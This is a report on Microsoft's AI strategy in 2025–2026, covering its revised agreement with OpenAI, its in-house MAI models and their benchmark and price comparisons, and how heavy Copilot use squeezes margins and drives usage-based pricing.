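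Between the October agreement and the April amendment, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing announced that day changed the October terms. The April amendment changed some of the most important terms. It let Amazon and Google sell OpenAI's models to their own cloud customers, which Microsoft had worked hard to prevent.

Microsoft may have lost less than it seems when it gave up the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models, which was only one part of what it got from OpenAI. Businesses already bought most of their access directly from OpenAI. Muppidi and Holmes estimated that services related to OpenAI's technology had brought Microsoft new revenue of more than twice the $13 billion it had invested, though its profit was smaller because it had to buy and run the servers behind much of that revenue.

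Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for more predictable terms. OpenAI's payments, which would have ended under the October agreement if OpenAI was found to have reached AGI, now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, unless they reach the cap first. Microsoft also stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and as a shareholder it still benefits when OpenAI sells through Amazon. The licence lets Microsoft keep OpenAI's models in Office until the end of 2032, even if Microsoft's own models disappoint.

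### Suleyman's "self-sufficiency"

After the October contract, Suleyman said his aim was self-sufficiency in AI. In June 2026, at its Build conference, Microsoft presented seven MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) listed "self-sufficiency across the entire stack" among the principles behind it. Microsoft meant owning the model, building its own training software, and designing its models together with its own chips.

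Unlike earlier distilled models such as Orca, MAI-Thinking-1 was trained without any other company's model as a teacher. Microsoft argued that a model that imitates another remains tied to its teacher's design and adapts poorly to new situations. The team still used distillation, but only from models it had made itself. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, the team first trained three specialist models, using rewards for correct mathematical answers, code that passed tests and sound judgement. It then distilled the three into one, and used another round of rewards to improve the model's safety and style and to stop it refusing harmless requests.

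Like MAI-1-preview, MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each word, but it still needs enough memory to hold all of them.

Mathematics was its strongest subject. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, it scored 97.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.1%, but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.8%. It trailed rivals on graduate-level science and on agentic coding, which involves programming tasks that take many steps. However, it matched Opus 4.6 on one agentic coding test, SWE-Bench Pro. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to Sonnet 4.6's.

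Ten months earlier, Microsoft's best public model had ranked 13th in a vote among users. MAI-Thinking-1 was close enough to the leading models for Microsoft to use it on some real work, though it did not replace the best model from either supplier. Microsoft opened MAI-Thinking-1 to outside developers as a public preview in August.

In early July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun to use MAI models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some requests in apps such as Excel and Outlook. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, summarised the report and attributed the change to cost and to data residency rules, which govern the country where a customer's data must stay. Microsoft was also testing its transcription model in Teams and Copilot and adding its image model to Bing and PowerPoint.

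MAI's share of Copilot's traffic was small. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of it, and Stan gave no percentage for MAI. Several of the new uses were for speech and pictures, where Microsoft could change supplier without replacing the models that write and analyse text. Microsoft was using its own models for jobs where they made financial sense and leaving the rest with its existing suppliers.

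### McLaughlin on the cost of AI

Since returning in October 2024, McLaughlin has mostly written about prices and costs in his bylined stories on Microsoft. He has also covered other companies, and in spring 2026 his author page listed recent stories about the departure of a product leader for Amazon's AI chips and Anthropic's hiring of Workday's chief technology officer. Holmes wrote the main stories about Microsoft adding Anthropic's models to Copilot, but McLaughlin's reporting helps explain why Microsoft would want to use cheaper models once it had them.

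In late 2024 Microsoft began to include Copilot in its consumer Office subscriptions. It had been selling the same features separately as Copilot Pro for $20 a month, and 9to5Mac's *Microsoft just learned its lesson about overcharging for AI features* called the change an admission that this strategy had failed. Microsoft extended the bundle to most of the world in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Holmes and McLaughlin later reported, in *Microsoft’s AI Bundle Gets In Trouble*, that Microsoft had raised the basic consumer price by 30% and that revenue from the business was growing at its fastest rate in years. Although Copilot may have failed as a separate product, customers paid for it when it was part of Office.

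Microsoft had more trouble getting business customers to pay for AI. In *How Microsoft Escaped the AI Margin Squeeze*, Holmes and McLaughlin reported that more people were using Microsoft's AI assistants but that many were not paying for them. Office subscribers could use Copilot Chat, which has features like ChatGPT's, at no extra cost. The full 365 Copilot started at $30 a month, which roughly doubled the price of an Office subscription.

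Holmes and McLaughlin also wrote about what happens to software sold per employee if AI reduces the number of employees. Rajesh Jha, a Microsoft executive vice president, had suggested that the company could also sell Office subscriptions for its customers' AI agents. The reporters presented this as a way out of a paradox, since Microsoft's sales pitch for AI implied fewer office workers to sell to. The extra subscriptions would protect Microsoft's revenue, but an agent can work all night, and a fixed monthly fee does not rise with the amount of work it does.

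Microsoft's cloud gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell to 67% in the last quarter of 2025. SAMexpert called this the lowest in about three years and quoted Microsoft, which attributed the fall to spending on AI infrastructure and "growing AI product usage".

Citing three current employees with direct knowledge of the decision, McLaughlin and Holmes reported on 26 March 2026 that Microsoft executives had told managers in Azure and the North American sales groups to suspend new hiring. They noted that Microsoft often slows hiring before its financial year ends in June, which makes the freeze weaker evidence of trouble. They also saw the freeze as part of a wider effort by technology companies to offset heavy spending on AI. According to Reuters' *Microsoft freezes hiring in major cloud, sales groups, The Information reports* (2026), executives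 cited the need to cut costs and raise margins, and the group that builds Copilot was still hiring.

A month later, after the next quarterly results, Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Microsoft Pushes Usage-Based Pricing as AI Eats into Cloud Margins* that Nadella was celebrating much heavier use of Microsoft's AI apps while that use lowered the cloud unit's margins. Microsoft responded by effectively raising prices. GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, would charge by usage from 1 June, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted. Microsoft could afford the lower margins, having made $31.8 billion in net income that quarter.

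A fixed price becomes a problem when employees make many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each request costs Microsoft five cents to answer. An employee with a $30 subscription who makes 200 requests a month costs Microsoft $10, and one who makes 600 uses up the entire fee. With a model that costs two cents per request, the second employee costs $12. Microsoft can fix the problem by charging heavy users more or by answering their requests more cheaply, and in 2026 it was doing both.

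Falling margins probably pushed Microsoft towards its own models, though this is an inference from two accounts. Holmes and McLaughlin linked the margins to Microsoft's prices, and Bloomberg's report, as Stan summarised it, linked the use of MAI models to cost. The pressure also grows as Copilot sells better. By August 2026 Microsoft had more than 30 million paid 365 Copilot seats, according to TechInformed, and was charging for usage as well as per seat in more of its AI products.

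### The November 2026 models

At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, Microsoft presented seven more MAI models and promoted them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the coding model MAI Code 2 had 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. A smaller version, MAI Code 2 Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and cost a fifth as much as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model, beat GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

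Taken together, the prices for MAI Code 2 imply that Opus 5.5 costs about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The gap may be wider for Microsoft's own products. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share in April, so its main cost for using them is running the servers, whereas it has to buy Claude. If cost decides which requests Microsoft moves to MAI, Anthropic may lose more of Copilot's traffic than OpenAI does, even though Microsoft set out to depend less on OpenAI.

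Microsoft built Decision-1.1, a model it sells under its own name, on Google's Gemma 4, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026). Decision-1.1 makes automatic decisions inside business software, and more than 4,000 companies were using it. Microsoft's general reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1, from June. The strongest price comparisons in November were for coding and security, where a test can often show whether the model succeeded, which is harder to do for writing in Word or summaries in Outlook.

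Microsoft is putting MAI Code 2 into GitHub Copilot first. Programmers have paid for Copilot by usage since June, so those who switch from Claude should see the difference in price on their bills.
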